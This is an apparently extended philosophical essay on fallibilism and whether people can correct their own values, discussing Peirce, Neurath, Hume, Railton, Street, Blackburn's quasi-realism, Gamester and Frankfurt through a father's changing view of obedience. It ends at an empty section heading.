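# Can we correct our own values? Fallibility, self-evaluation and revision without an external standard

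## The question and its terms

People change their minds about what matters as well as about what is true. Philosophers who study changes in values ask when such a change corrects a mistake and when it only replaces one value with another. This is hard to tell because a person can judge an old value only by other values, which may also be mistaken.

A father prized obedience while his children were small. He praised the child who did as she was told at once, and he treated argument as insolence. Twenty years later, he thinks he prized obedience too much. His children grew up good at following instructions but slow to trust their own judgement. He says his earlier view was a mistake, rather than that his tastes have changed.

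To explain why his earlier view was an error, the father will probably point to the timid adults. But a man who still prized obedience could see courtesy and restraint in the same adults. The facts count against the old value only once someone has decided that timidity is worse than insolence.

Who is entitled to say that it was an error? The older father knows how the children turned out, which the younger one could not. But he no longer has to get three children ready every morning, and his view may have changed only because the views of the people around him did. The children should also be heard, since they lived under the rule, though it helped to form their opinion of it.

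The opposite change might seem just as much of a gain. Imagine a neighbour who began as an easy-going parent and concluded at sixty that he had valued obedience too little. He tells the same kind of story, with the same regret and sense of finally seeing clearly. Both men may be right because their families differed, or something may mark one change as better than the other. If neither is true, a person who calls his change a "correction" is only reporting which values he now holds.

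### Wanting, valuing and correcting

In this report, a value is something a person treats as worth wanting, protecting or living by, which is more than just wanting it. When the father wants quiet on a given evening, he would not think less of himself if he stopped wanting it. But at thirty he would have thought less of himself if he had stopped caring about obedience. An evaluation is a judgement that something is good, bad, better or worse, such as the father's earlier judgement that obedience matters more than candour.

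Values change for many reasons, including tiredness and the influence of new in-laws, but a change is a correction only if it reduces error. The easy cases involve errors of fact. If the father prized obedience only because he believed that obedient children become happy adults, and then learned that this was false, he has corrected a belief about means, while his concern for their happiness is unchanged. The case is harder if he had the facts right and still gave obedience too much weight.

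A correction can improve a view without making it right. *Inductive Fallibilism*, a chapter on the reliability of science, describes a science as a sequence of stages in which later results correct falsehoods in earlier ones and are then corrected themselves. Each stage can be less wrong than the last without anyone being certain of having reached the truth. The father might likewise claim only that his present view is better than the one he held at thirty. Transition arguments support a move from one view to another in this way, without treating the second as final. But the scientists in that account can tell from experience that a later stage corrected an earlier one, and the father still has to explain how he can tell that his own view has improved.

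### Admitting error without doubting everything

Fallibilism about values is the view that any evaluation may be mistaken and that none is exempt from revision. It extends an older thesis about belief, which was named by the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), a founder of pragmatism. In the lecture *Fallibilism, Continuity, and Evolution*, Peirce argued that in all positive reasoning we judge a whole collection by a sample, and the unexamined part may be utterly different. Reasoning therefore never gives us absolute certainty, and he thought that revelation, innate truths and direct experience don't either. He confined the doctrine to questions of fact, and held that "twice two is four" belongs to a system of numbers that people made. But he asked his audience whether any of them would stake a fortune against one cent even on that, since a hypnotist might have planted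 the idea.

Peirce did not extend the doctrine to values in that lecture. He gave the wrongness of murder and theft as an example of something "practically and substantially infallible". The argument from sampling also does not carry over to values as it stands. The father's belief that obedient children thrive generalises from a sample, but his regard for obedience is not obviously a generalisation.

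According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatism* (2008), Hilary Putnam, a Harvard philosopher who helped to revive pragmatism, counted among its marks both a willingness to embrace fallibilism and a rejection of the dichotomy between fact and value. Anyone who accepts both has no obvious reason to limit fallibilism to facts. Those who keep the dichotomy need some other reason to extend fallibilism to values, and the ways in which people acquire their values supply one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallibilism* explains how someone can be fallible in believing that two and two make four, even though that could not be false. The fallibility lies in how the person came to believe it. A pupil who learned his sums by rote from an unreliable teacher has a true belief, but he got it in a way that can also produce false ones. If the father took his regard for obedience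 from his own father, who was wrong about a good deal else, he is in the pupil's position, even if the truth about obedience could never have been otherwise.

None of this implies that all evaluations are false, or that anyone must feel unsure of them. The same encyclopedia distinguishes the doubt that a person's evidence leaves room for from the doubt he feels, and compares the case of a tyrant who sincerely claims a clear conscience at the end of his life. What matters is whether his conscience ought to be clear. Likewise, the father's serenity at thirty was no evidence that he was right, and his unease at fifty does not by itself prove that he had been wrong.

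That any of my values may be mistaken does not mean I should doubt all of them. Peirce argued against universal doubt in *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities* (1868), where he attacked René Descartes for wanting philosophy to begin with it. "We cannot begin with complete doubt", Peirce wrote. People start with prejudices that it does not occur to them to question, and resolving to question everything produces only a pretence of doubt. Real doubt needs a positive reason. The father's doubt might have begun when his grown daughter telephoned to ask whether she was allowed to change jobs. Her question gave him a reason to doubt the worth of obedience, but not to doubt that cruelty is bad. The entry *Fallibilism* describes the resulting attitude as openness to argument combined with treating a matter as settled for present inquiry and action. The father can listen to every objection to obedience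 and still expect a grandchild to stop at the kerb when he shouts.

In the same paper, Peirce advised that reasoning should resemble a cable of many slender fibres rather than a chain, which fails at its weakest link. In the father's case, the fibres are his daughter's timidity, his son's resentment, his wife's old objections and his memories of his own boyhood. None of these settles the matter alone, but together they are stronger evidence, provided they are independent. If he began to notice the resentment and recall the objections only after he had changed his mind, he is counting one piece of evidence as four.

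Peirce also thought it pernicious to make single individuals the absolute judges of truth. He argued that if disciplined and candid people examine a theory and reject it, its author ought to begin to doubt it. That gives the father's wife and children some standing to say he is wrong. It helps less where everyone had the same upbringing, since people in a village where children are beaten may all approve of the practice.

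Later in the lecture on fallibilism, Peirce argued that even a tiny possibility of error matters, because a claim to certainty can block the road of inquiry by leading people to throw away facts that do not fit it. A father who is certain about the value of obedience, for example, will put his daughter's phone call down to good manners. Some critics doubt that Peirce can hold this view without sliding into scepticism. *The Importance of Being Earnest* argues that he avoids scepticism only by accepting metaphysical commitments that other fallibilists now reject. *Charles S. Peirce's Universal Fallibilism* concludes that a fallibilism that exempts nothing can be consistent, provided that we think of knowledge as something that evolves. Fallibilism about values raises a similar puzzle, because people value the readiness to revise, so that readiness is open to revision too.

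### Two senses of reflexivity

The word "reflexivity" covers two ways in which valuing applies to itself. One is self-evaluation, in which valuers evaluate themselves and their ways of valuing. The father may notice that he sides with whichever child spoke to him last, and think less of himself for it. He is then judging his own judgement, and he has to use that same judgement to do it.

The other is feedback, in which describing or judging a value changes it. Suppose the daughter asks him what he had really wanted all those years, and he answers "respect". He had never separated respect from obedience before. Once he has said it, he begins to care about respect and finds that he can let obedience go. His answer partly created the value it described. The pragmatist John Dewey (1859–1952) held something similar about inquiry in general. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account,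 Dewey's inquirer starts from a situation that is objectively indeterminate, and the inquiry changes the situation as well as the inquirer's opinion of it.

Feedback makes errors in values harder to catch. An astronomer can check a description against the planet because describing the planet does not change it. The father's description, however, changed what he was describing, and a social scientist who asks people to state their values may give them values they did not have before.

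### A value behind every value

Suppose someone now presses the father for reasons. He says he prized obedience too much because it made his children less independent. Asked why independence matters more, he says that independent people can leave a bad job or a bad marriage. If he is then asked why that matters, he has three options. He can keep citing further values, but then the justification seems never to be finished. He can return to a value he has already used, but then he assumes what he set out to support. Or he can stop at one value and decline to defend it, which looks like dogma.

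The argument descends from the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Skepticism* sets out a version for moral beliefs. If a moral belief is justified, it is justified either by inference from other beliefs or without any inference. The sceptic rejects the second option, because people who know that they disagree cannot all be justified in keeping their beliefs without inference, and because psychologists have found that framing and misleading emotions distort moral judgements. The inference cannot rest on purely factual premises, on the maxim that no "ought" follows from an "is". Premises about rationality or impartiality do not look morally neutral either, because rival accounts of rationality lead to contrary moral conclusions. That leaves moral premises, which need support themselves, so the chain of inference either never ends or becomes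 circular. The sceptic rejects both and concludes that nobody is ever justified in believing any moral claim.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise, and philosophers have tried rejecting nearly all of them. Intuitionists stop the chain at moral truths that they take to be self-evident. Reliabilists stop it at beliefs that come from a reliable process, and contextualists stop it where the context calls for no further argument. Others try to derive moral conclusions from facts or from norms of rationality. The few philosophers who defend the endless chain are called infinitists. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology*, their view requires that no reason contain the belief it supports and that no reason be good enough without a further one.

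Coherentists accept something closer to the circle. They hold that a belief is supported by fitting into a coherent body of beliefs, not that it can be inferred from itself. Reflective equilibrium, the state in which principles and particular judgements have come to support one another, is the best-known form of this idea in ethics. The father's case shows how much coherence leaves undecided, since obedience, order and respect for elders fit together very well, but so do independence, candour and a tolerance for noise. Sceptics object on this ground that many incompatible systems are coherent, and that coherence is no evidence of a link to anything outside the system.

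The regress threatens justification, which is different from being right. A father who cannot defend his new view may still have found the better one. The sceptic's pattern also applies to beliefs of every kind, which raises the question of why it should be a particular worry for values. *Moral Skepticism* (2014) grants that the general arguments for scepticism apply to moral views, and adds that these views invite doubt even if general scepticism is false. One reason is that we can check many other beliefs against something independent of them. If the father misremembers the year his son left school, the school's records can correct him without relying on his memory. An external standard for values would likewise test them without relying on the values being tested, but philosophers disagree about whether anything could do this.

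### Rebuilding at sea

Peirce rejected the demand that drives the regress, that reasoning must rest on first principles or ultimate facts. Peirce held that reasoning starts from what the people concerned do not in fact doubt, though they may come to doubt any of it later. The most famous image of this idea comes from Otto Neurath, a Viennese philosopher and social scientist, who described sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea and can never start afresh from the bottom. When they take out a beam, they replace it at once, and the rest of the ship keeps them afloat meanwhile. In the end they may have replaced the whole ship. Neurath used the image as early as 1913 and contrasted it with Descartes's image of a house that the owner pulls down and rebuilds from its foundations.

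Applied to values, the image implies that we can revise them piecemeal. The father relies on his concern for his children's welfare while he replaces his regard for obedience. Next year he may rely on candour to question what he has been counting as welfare. He leaves some value unexamined at every moment, but no value has to stay unexamined for good, and that greatly weakens the charge of dogma. The German philosopher Paul Lorenzen, writing about language and knowledge in 1968, objected that a crew could jump overboard and build a new raft while swimming. It is hard to see how this would work for values, since the swimmer would have to choose a design without wanting the raft for anything.

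The image leaves open how the sailors know that a new plank is better. On a real ship they can check for water in the hold, which comes in whatever the crew believes about carpentry. The father's possible signs of a leak are regret, quarrels, an unhappy child, and two values that require opposite things on the same evening. But a stricter man would read the quarrels as a sign of slack discipline, and regret is evidence only to someone who already trusts it. Working slowly is no safeguard either, because a crew can turn a sound ship into a poor one plank by plank, approving each replacement while standing on the previous one. "Better" may also not refer to a single scale, since a plank can be both stronger and heavier than the one it replaces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Otto Neurath* credits Neurath, in his economic work, with stressing that evaluation by several criteria is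 unavoidable.

### What each kind of evidence could contribute

Philosophers can work out what an error in values would be, and whether a person can show that one view improves on another without knowing which view is best, but argument alone can't establish how often people do this. Modellers can use formal models to work out whether a procedure for revising values reaches a stable result, and whether that result is the same from different starting points. Agreement from many starting points would be informative, but it would depend on the rule the modeller chose for what counts as an improvement.

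Studies of individuals can show whether people change their values when they examine them, and whether the change lasts, though the questioning itself can affect the results. To call the change an improvement, a researcher must supply a measure of improvement, such as consistency or the person's own later approval. The father's easy-going neighbour would pass the test of later approval as easily as the father does. Historical cases cover generations and include the reasons that reformers and their opponents gave at the time, but the people who study them now were brought up by the winning side. Surveys can establish how many people hold a value and whether that number is rising or falling. If they found that parents everywhere had stopped prizing obedience, the father would learn that others shared his view, but he would still have to ask whether they were right.

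## Arguments about what an error in values could be

When the father says that he was wrong to prize obedience so much, he could mean several things. He may mean that he relied on a false belief, that obedience clashed with other things he cared about, or that he would have cared less about obedience if he had known more. Or he may mean that obedience is worth less than he thought, whatever he or anyone else would have said. Philosophers have built theories of error on each of these ideas, and every theory has trouble with some case.

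### False beliefs and conflicting values

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that a passion can be unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief about what exists or about how to achieve an end. Strictly, he added, the judgement is then at fault and not the passion. A man who craves a fruit because he expects it to taste good will lose the craving once he believes it is bitter. But Hume saw nothing contrary to reason in a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched.

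Anyone can check whether the fruit is bitter without caring whether the man gets to eat it, so the belief has an external standard even if the craving has none. Hume's account does badly when a value persists after the belief that produced it is gone. Suppose a villager hates the family next door because he thinks they poisoned his well. A chemist finds the water clean, and the villager accepts this but goes on hating them. His hatred no longer rests on any belief, so Hume has no error to point to, even though most people would say that the villager had got worse.

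Perhaps his hatred is a mistake because it conflicts with other things he values, such as fairness. But two values can require incompatible actions on a particular occasion without either being an error. The British philosopher Bernard Williams made this point about obligations in his 1965 paper *Ethical Consistency*. Someone who can keep only one of two promises may reasonably regret breaking the other, and his regret would make no sense if the broken promise had turned out not to bind him. For a conflict to show that a value is mistaken, holding one value must mean condemning the other.

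A conflict between two values does not show which one should go. Jonathan Bennett's 1974 paper *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* compares two people whose sympathies opposed their principles. Mark Twain's Huck believes he ought to hand over Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but sympathy stops him. Heinrich Himmler, speaking to SS generals in 1943, acknowledged that mass murder was hard on the men who carried it out and praised them for going through with it. Huck could have removed his conflict by giving up his belief in slavery, and an SS man could have removed his by ceasing to feel anything for his victims. Someone who judges changes in values only by whether they remove conflicts must rate these two equally.

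### What a better-informed self would want

Idealisation defines a person's correct values as those he would hold under improved conditions, and an error as a departure from them. In his 1986 paper *Moral Realism*, the American philosopher Peter Railton gave the example of Lonnie, a traveller abroad who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has complete knowledge of Lonnie's body, mind and circumstances and reasons without error. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear liquids, so on this account clear liquids are good for Lonnie. Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want because Lonnie-Plus has no need to learn anything and might want quite different things for himself.

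The American philosopher David Lewis proposed a broader theory in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989). He held that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, meaning the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. For Lewis, valuing something was wanting to want it. By "we" he meant the speaker and people with similar dispositions, so the theory allows different populations to have different values. He also admitted that seasickness and petty sleaze might have been values if we had been differently disposed. This bothered him, and he concluded that what his theory describes deserves the name "value" only imperfectly.

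The Australian philosopher Michael Smith tried to avoid that relativity in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He argued that a person has reason to do what he would want himself to do if he were fully rational. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates well, which includes making his desires more unified and coherent. Smith predicted that all fully rational people would agree about what to do in any given circumstances. He accepted that if they would not, there are no reasons of the kind people ordinarily talk about.

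These theories cover cases that Hume's leaves out. The father may have believed at thirty that strict rules frighten some children, but he had never pictured what it is like to be frightened at dinner every evening. Picturing it might have changed what he valued without correcting any belief, and Lewis could then say he had been in error.

### Which improvements, and whose?

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch argued that people who think values depend on our responses can't give the obvious reason for caring what someone would value if he were better informed and more imaginative. We usually prefer good conditions because they help us detect what is already there, as good light helps us read a thermometer. People who hold this view can't say that information and imagination help us see what is already valuable. They can reply that people care about being informed, but then they are using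 one of people's present values to choose the test for the rest, and someone who trusted his gut over any amount of information would choose a different test.

In his 1994 paper *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, David Sobel doubted that anyone could meet the conditions. He argued that a person cannot compare all the lives open to her just by reading reports of them, because part of what makes a life good is what it is like to live it. Yet some lives depend on ignorance. An adviser who remembers a career in New York cannot share the experiences of an Amish woman who has never learned how other people live. Sobel considered an adviser who lives each life in turn, forgets it before beginning the next and recovers all the memories at the end. He saw no reason to trust her ranking of the lives after the shock of recovering those memories. He also worried that she would look back on ordinary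 life as many people look on severe brain damage, and would wish her former self dead.

Connie Rosati raised a related objection a year later in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*. Which lives people can appreciate depends partly on their temperament, and a temperament that helps them appreciate one life keeps them from appreciating others. A shy woman may see what is good about solitude only because she is shy. If her fully informed adviser must also be bold to appreciate a life on the stage, there may be no single point of view from which to compare the two lives. And if full information changed her character, she could fairly ask why that different person's preferences should govern her.

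A defender can make the weaker claim that more information usually helps, so an adviser who has lived three of the lives is worth hearing. That seems right for most practical purposes, but it isn't enough to define error, because partial improvements can lead to different conclusions. The American philosopher Joe Carlsmith developed this difficulty in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021). There are many ways to idealise a person, and the resulting selves may disagree about what to value and which of them to trust. Suppose that one version of the father spends ten years reading about child development, another spends them living with families unlike his own, and the two reach different verdicts on obedience. His present attitudes may not settle which version he should follow. Carlsmith argued that in such a case there may be nothing left for the father to discover, and he would have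 to choose.

If fully rational people would agree, as Smith predicts, the difficulty would disappear. His prediction remains a conjecture because there are no fully rational people to compare.

### Caligula

Bex-Priestley (2018), in *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism*, credits Allan Gibbard with the hardest case, an imaginary Caligula whose only aim is to make others suffer as much as possible. He has no false beliefs, so he makes no error on Hume's account. He knows exactly how much the rack hurts and likes it for that reason, and he has no tender feelings that conflict with torture. The fuller information and livelier imagination that Railton and Lewis call for would only make him better at torture. Smith has to say that Caligula would give up torture if he were fully rational, but it is hard to identify where his reasoning goes wrong.

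Sharon Street, an American philosopher, accepts the result. She discussed such "ideally coherent eccentrics" in her 2009 paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, named after Derek Parfit's imaginary man who does not mind any agony he will suffer on a future Tuesday. Street holds that a person's reasons depend on his own evaluative attitudes, so a perfectly coherent Caligula would have good reason to torture people. She qualifies this by adding that the rest of us would have every reason to stop him, and that a creature whose attitudes all fitted the aim of torturing people would be so unlike a human being that our reactions to human sadists are a poor guide to him. The sadists we know of also want friends, fear pain and resent injustice to themselves, so an argument could usually appeal to one of these attitudes.

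That makes Caligula less of a practical worry, but the example is meant to test definitions, not to show how people behave. Most people who hear about him want to say that he is mistaken and not merely unusual. They can't say so under any of the theories discussed so far without an additional assumption.

### Facts that hold whatever anyone thinks

Realists can say that Caligula is wrong about what is valuable, because they think there are facts about value that don't depend on what anyone thinks or would think after reflection. On this view, an error in values is much like an error about the height of a mountain.

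The drawback is that nothing Caligula would count as an improvement in his thinking will lead him to the truth. Gamester (2021) points out in *Fallibility without Facts* that if realism is true, there is no obvious guarantee in advance that anyone's best efforts at reflection will match the facts, including those of the father and the people who condemn Caligula. A standard can exist and be out of reach. For example, Julius Caesar had an exact number of hairs on his head when he died, and nobody will ever find it out. With values, even a person who had got one right might have no way to tell. The father's change of mind about obedience might feel exactly the same whether it brought him closer to the fact or took him further away.

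Street had turned this into an argument against realism in her 2006 paper *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. She began from the claim that natural selection has strongly shaped what human beings value. Nearly everyone thinks they have more reason to help their own children than a stranger's, and creatures who thought so would have left more descendants. Charles Darwin had remarked that if people grew up under the conditions of hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Street asked realists how this influence is related to the independent facts about value they believe in.

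Suppose selection shaped our values without any relation to independent facts about what is valuable. Street compared this to setting sail for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the course. The boat might get there, but only by luck. Suppose instead that selection favoured ancestors who could perceive what is really valuable. Street thought this was a poor scientific hypothesis, because a simpler one explains the same behaviour without assuming a faculty for detecting value. Parents who value their children feed them, and fed children survive, whether or not any independent fact makes children valuable. Either way, the realist is left with facts about value that we have no reason to think we have grasped.

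Some realists, including William FitzPatrick, answer that selection gave us a general capacity to reason, which people have since used for things that didn't help their ancestors survive. Physicists used it to work out quantum mechanics, and reformers could likewise have used it to work out that slavery is wrong. Street had already replied that people can only evaluate their values using other values, which selection also shaped. Physicists can check their reasoning against instruments that don't depend on it, which weakens the comparison with physics.

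David Enoch, here defending realism, suggested in 2010 that a third factor could explain why our values match the truths about value. Suppose that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection pushed our ancestors towards valuing whatever helped them survive, so their values would have leaned towards the truth even though facts about value cause nothing. The obvious objection is that Enoch defends our values by assuming one of them. He can reply that eyesight has the same problem, since nobody can show that their eyes are reliable without using them. But Darwin's bee-people could assume that killing one's brothers is good and conclude, in the same way, that their own values lean towards the truth.

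Katia Vavova's 2014 paper *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* argues that we need some idea of what is true about value to learn that selection has led us astray. If we set aside every evaluative belief, we have no such idea, and so no grounds for thinking that we have missed the truth. If we may keep some, we can check the rest against them, and the rest do not look hopeless. I think this is the best of the replies. It blocks the inference from "selection shaped our values" to "our values are probably wrong", but it leaves realists without any positive evidence that they are right.

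### Does it matter where a value came from?

Smaller claims about origins are more persuasive. A landlord's belief that high rents are good for tenants, for example, is suspiciously convenient. Critics often say such arguments commit the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a view by its source instead of its merits. A bad source doesn't make a belief false, but it can show that the person would have held the belief whether or not it was true, in which case his holding it is no evidence that it is true.

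To apply this to values, we have to say which sources are bad. Smyth (2022) disputes the common idea that self-interest necessarily distorts moral belief. One example in his favour is that enslaved people had a strong interest in believing that slavery was wrong, and nobody should discount their judgement for that reason.

The German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche made the most famous use of histories of this kind. He wrote that a critique of moral values requires knowledge of the circumstances in which they grew. Rodríguez-Navas observes in *Nietzsche's Project of Reevaluation* that Nietzsche here makes history a requirement for the critique without equating the two. Nietzsche also described the three essays of his *Genealogy* as preliminary studies. On this reading, he may escape the charge of judging values by their origins alone.

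Nietzsche still faces what the philosopher Aaron Ridley and others call the authority problem. To re-evaluate our values, he seems to need values of his own. Unless those are immune to re-evaluation, he has told us only how our values look to someone with his preferences. He can't claim that immunity, because he denied that any value holds unconditionally. Ridley's solution is that Nietzsche criticises his readers by standards they already accept. Rodríguez-Navas instead questions whether a re-evaluation has to be grounded in any evaluative standpoint, and points out that Nietzsche said he had used one of his own books to free himself from idealism. But a book could free a reader from idealism or from kindness, and the reader would need some standard to tell which change was a correction.

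### Mistakes without facts

Expressivists try to make sense of error without independent facts about value. They hold that "eating meat is wrong" expresses an attitude such as disapproval rather than describing the world. Early expressivists accepted that such sentences are neither true nor false. The British philosopher Simon Blackburn thought this gave up too much of ordinary moral talk, and his quasi-realism tries to show that expressivists are entitled to it. Part of this is easy, because if calling a claim true adds nothing to making it, someone who disapproves of eating meat can also say it is *true* that eating meat is wrong. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism*, quasi-realists differ from realists in denying that moral facts explain anything.

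Calling moral views true or false doesn't help someone who doubts their own. Suppose Wilma thinks eating meat is wrong and Victor thinks it is fine. She can call her view true and his false, but she still can't say what it would mean for hers to be false.

Blackburn answered in *Ruling Passions* (1998) that people admire certain qualities in those who judge, such as information, sensitivity, imagination, maturity and coherence. Wilma knows that other people form bad opinions because they lack these qualities, and it would be "unpardonably smug" to exempt herself. When she says that she might be mistaken, she is worrying that she would give up her view if she had more of them. To investigate, she relies on some of her values while she examines others, as Neurath's sailors stand on one part of their boat while they inspect another.

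Egan (2007), in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, found a case that Blackburn's proposal can't handle. He called a belief stable if no change that the believer would regard as an improvement would lead her to abandon it. A fundamental error is a stable belief that is mistaken. On Blackburn's proposal, Wilma can think her view about meat is mistaken only if she thinks some improvement might make her drop it, but to think the view is stable, she has to think that none would. So she can't coherently suspect herself of fundamental error. She can coherently attribute one to Caligula, whose opinion of torture survives every change that *he* would call an improvement, because she doesn't share his idea of an improvement. Wilma thus has a guarantee, before she looks at any evidence, against a kind of error that others can make. Egan concluded that Blackburn was committed to the smugness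 he had disowned.

Blackburn replied in 2009 that Egan had conflated two claims. The first is that a view must be true if no change that Wilma *would recognise as* an improvement would undermine it. The second is that a view must be true if no change that *is* an improvement would undermine it. Blackburn accepted only the second, but Egan's argument needs the first. Ridge (2015), in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, agrees that Egan conflates them. But for an expressivist, to call a change an improvement is to approve of it, so expressivists have to explain what state of mind Wilma is in when she thinks that a change might be an improvement although she would never recognise it as one. Sebastian Köhler argued in 2015 that Blackburn had not described a coherent state of mind that this could be.

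Ridge tried to show how Wilma could think that her view is stable and still allow that it could be mistaken. He is sure that a pen would fall if he dropped it, but he allows that it might not, since he hasn't ruled out every strange possibility. Wilma can be just as sure that her view would survive improvement and still allow that it might not. Gamester objects that this doesn't answer Egan, who asked whether her view could be stable and mistaken at once. Ridge's example doesn't show that it could, because it can't be true both that the pen would fall if dropped and that it wouldn't. Ridge also considered a Wilma who is certain that no possible improvement could dislodge her view. He conceded that she does have immunity from error, but argued that anyone that certain is already smug, whatever her theory of ethics. Ridge himself would not give zero probability even to nihilism.

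Bex-Priestley thinks the immunity remains even if Wilma only wonders whether her view is stable. If she is an expressivist, she must accept that her view is true if it is stable, and no realist would accept that about herself. He accepts this result. He says that each of his moral views might be false, but that he can't coherently think his false ones are beyond correction, though he can think this about Caligula's. He doesn't think this is conceited, since experience tells him that the people he meets can correct themselves as well as he can. This seems adequate as an account of everyday doubt, and the father needs nothing more to reconsider obedience. But Bex-Priestley gives up the thought that he himself might be in Caligula's position.

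In *Gibbardian Humility*, Lenman (2014) imagines the Others, clever beings in a remote galaxy who have horrible moral beliefs. He says he sees no point in declaring them wrong, because he does not have to share a moral community with them. Gamester asks what Lenman will say if the Others travel to Earth.

In Gamester's own account, a person's outlook includes standards for judging outlooks, including that outlook itself. One outlook is *accessible* from another if she can reach it by a series of steps, each of which is an improvement by the standards she holds when she takes it. Those standards may change along the way. Wilma's improvement set, W, contains her present outlook and every outlook accessible from it. An outlook is a *stable point* for a judgement if it includes the judgement and every outlook accessible from it does too. W *favours* a judgement if every outlook in W either is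 a stable point for it or has one accessible from it. In a first version of the account, it is determinately correct for Wilma to believe that eating meat is wrong if and only if W favours that judgement, and determinately incorrect if and only if W favours the opposite judgement.

W may favour neither view if Wilma's conclusion is path dependent, meaning that it depends on the order in which she improves her thinking. Suppose she would permanently conclude that eating meat is wrong if she first learned more about animals, but that it is permissible if she first made her principles more coherent. Gamester remarks that she might as well flip a coin. He treats such questions as indeterminate, like exactly how hard a tap on the shoulder has to be before it is impermissible.

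This first version is as smug as Blackburn's, since it refers only to Wilma's improvements. Gamester therefore adds Victor's set, V, to Wilma's, W, and requires the union, W ∪ V, to favour the judgement. If W favours one answer and V favours the other, neither answer is determinately correct, and neither person has an advantage. He can't add everyone's set, because Caligula's would make the wrongness of torture indeterminate. So he adds only the outlooks that Wilma's own successful inquiry would lead her to judge reasonable. She still claims an advantage over Caligula, but because he judges badly by her standards, not because she is Wilma.

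An obvious worry is that this makes much of ethics indeterminate. Gamester doubts that it does, because he suspects that people who defend eating meat always lack some information, sensitivity or coherence, and that reflection could change their minds. He gives no evidence for this beyond his own confidence, and defenders of meat could suspect the same of him. His stronger reply is that if careful people really would disagree forever, a realist has to conclude that some of them can never reach the truth however well they reflect, which is no more attractive than saying that there is no determinate answer.

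The account also assumes that anyone could recognise the features that make an outlook better without making a value judgement. This is plausible for information, but Gamester acknowledges that it is doubtful for sensitivity and maturity, which he uses only as stand-ins. Caligula can also copy the construction. He can start from his own outlook, admit only the outlooks that his inquiry would endorse, and find that torture is determinately right. Wilma can say that he is wrong, and her reasons go beyond a bare preference for herself, but they all come from standards that she would accept and he would not. Gamester does not make correctness relative to the starting point, though he leaves that option open.

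In *Fallibility for Expressivists*, Beddor offers another expressivist account of self-doubt besides Blackburn's. Beddor proposes that someone who says "I believe that lying is wrong, but I might be mistaken" is expressing uncertainty about morality, and then has to explain that uncertainty in expressivist terms. Gamester (2025), in *Expressivism and moral vagueness*, extends his treatment of indeterminacy to borderline cases, which he explains as questions that resist inquiry. Streumer (2025), in *Quasi-Realism for Realists*, argues that reductive realists can borrow the expressivists' strategy to answer a common charge against them, that on their theory two people with conflicting values can both be right. He considers the remaining difference between the two camps unimportant.

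## Arguments about judging one's own valuing

Wilma tests her view about meat by standards that are also her own, and the father reviews his regard for obedience in the same way. Philosophers have offered several accounts of how people do this, though most of them wanted to explain freedom or personhood, not to show that anyone's values are right. Each account therefore raises the question of whether someone who passes its test learns anything more than that he approves of his values by his own standards.

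### Wanting to want something

People have views about whether they would be better if their desires were different, while a dog that wants its dinner has none. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, called these second-order desires, meaning desires to have or not to have other desires. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for their drug, to understand them better, while being determined never to take it. More often people want a particular desire to move them to act, which Frankfurt called a second-order volition. He called a creature without second-order volitions a "wanton" and did not count it as a person.

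Frankfurt's best-known example compares three addicts with the same physical addiction. The unwilling addict hates his craving, fights it and always loses. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, but he wants to act on the desire to refrain, so he can say that the craving moves him against his will. The wanton addict may have the same two desires, but he does not care which one he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to revive it if it began to fade.

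The willing and the unwilling addict both evaluate themselves and reach opposite verdicts. Frankfurt's theory favours neither verdict. He acknowledged in a footnote that a person may form second-order volitions capriciously and without serious thought, and that these volitions express evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences.

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objected that a desire gains no authority by being about another desire. If an addict has a craving and also wants to be rid of it, a desire about how that conflict should end is just another desire in the conflict. He may not care whether his second-order desires prevail, which would make him a wanton at the second level. Adding a third level does not help, because he may not care whether those desires prevail either.

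Frankfurt had anticipated the regress and thought a person could end it without being arbitrary, because a decisive commitment to one desire "resounds" through all the higher levels of desire and leaves no further question to ask. Watson thought this was just a refusal to go on asking. He added that if commitment can end the regress, the higher levels are unnecessary, because a person can commit himself directly to a course of action.

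Frankfurt took up the charge of arbitrariness in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), which *Desires and Beliefs* (Smith and Sayre-McCord 2014) cites as the further development of his idea. He compared committing oneself to checking a sum. Someone who adds up a column of figures and then adds it again could go on checking forever, but she stops because she is confident that another check would give the same total, and stopping there is not arbitrary. He proposed that a commitment is decisive when someone makes it without reservation, believing that no further accurate inquiry would require him to change his mind.

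Frankfurt's comparison between reflecting on one's desires and checking a sum explains why a sensible person can stop reflecting, but it does not explain how reflection could correct that person's values. Adding a column a second time is a check because the column has a right total, which does not depend on what the person adding it would accept. The willing addict can also be confident that more reflection would not change his mind. Frankfurt did not claim that such confidence makes a person's values right, and in *The Reasons of Love* (2004) he allowed that a wholehearted person could be thoroughly wicked.

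### Wanting against valuing

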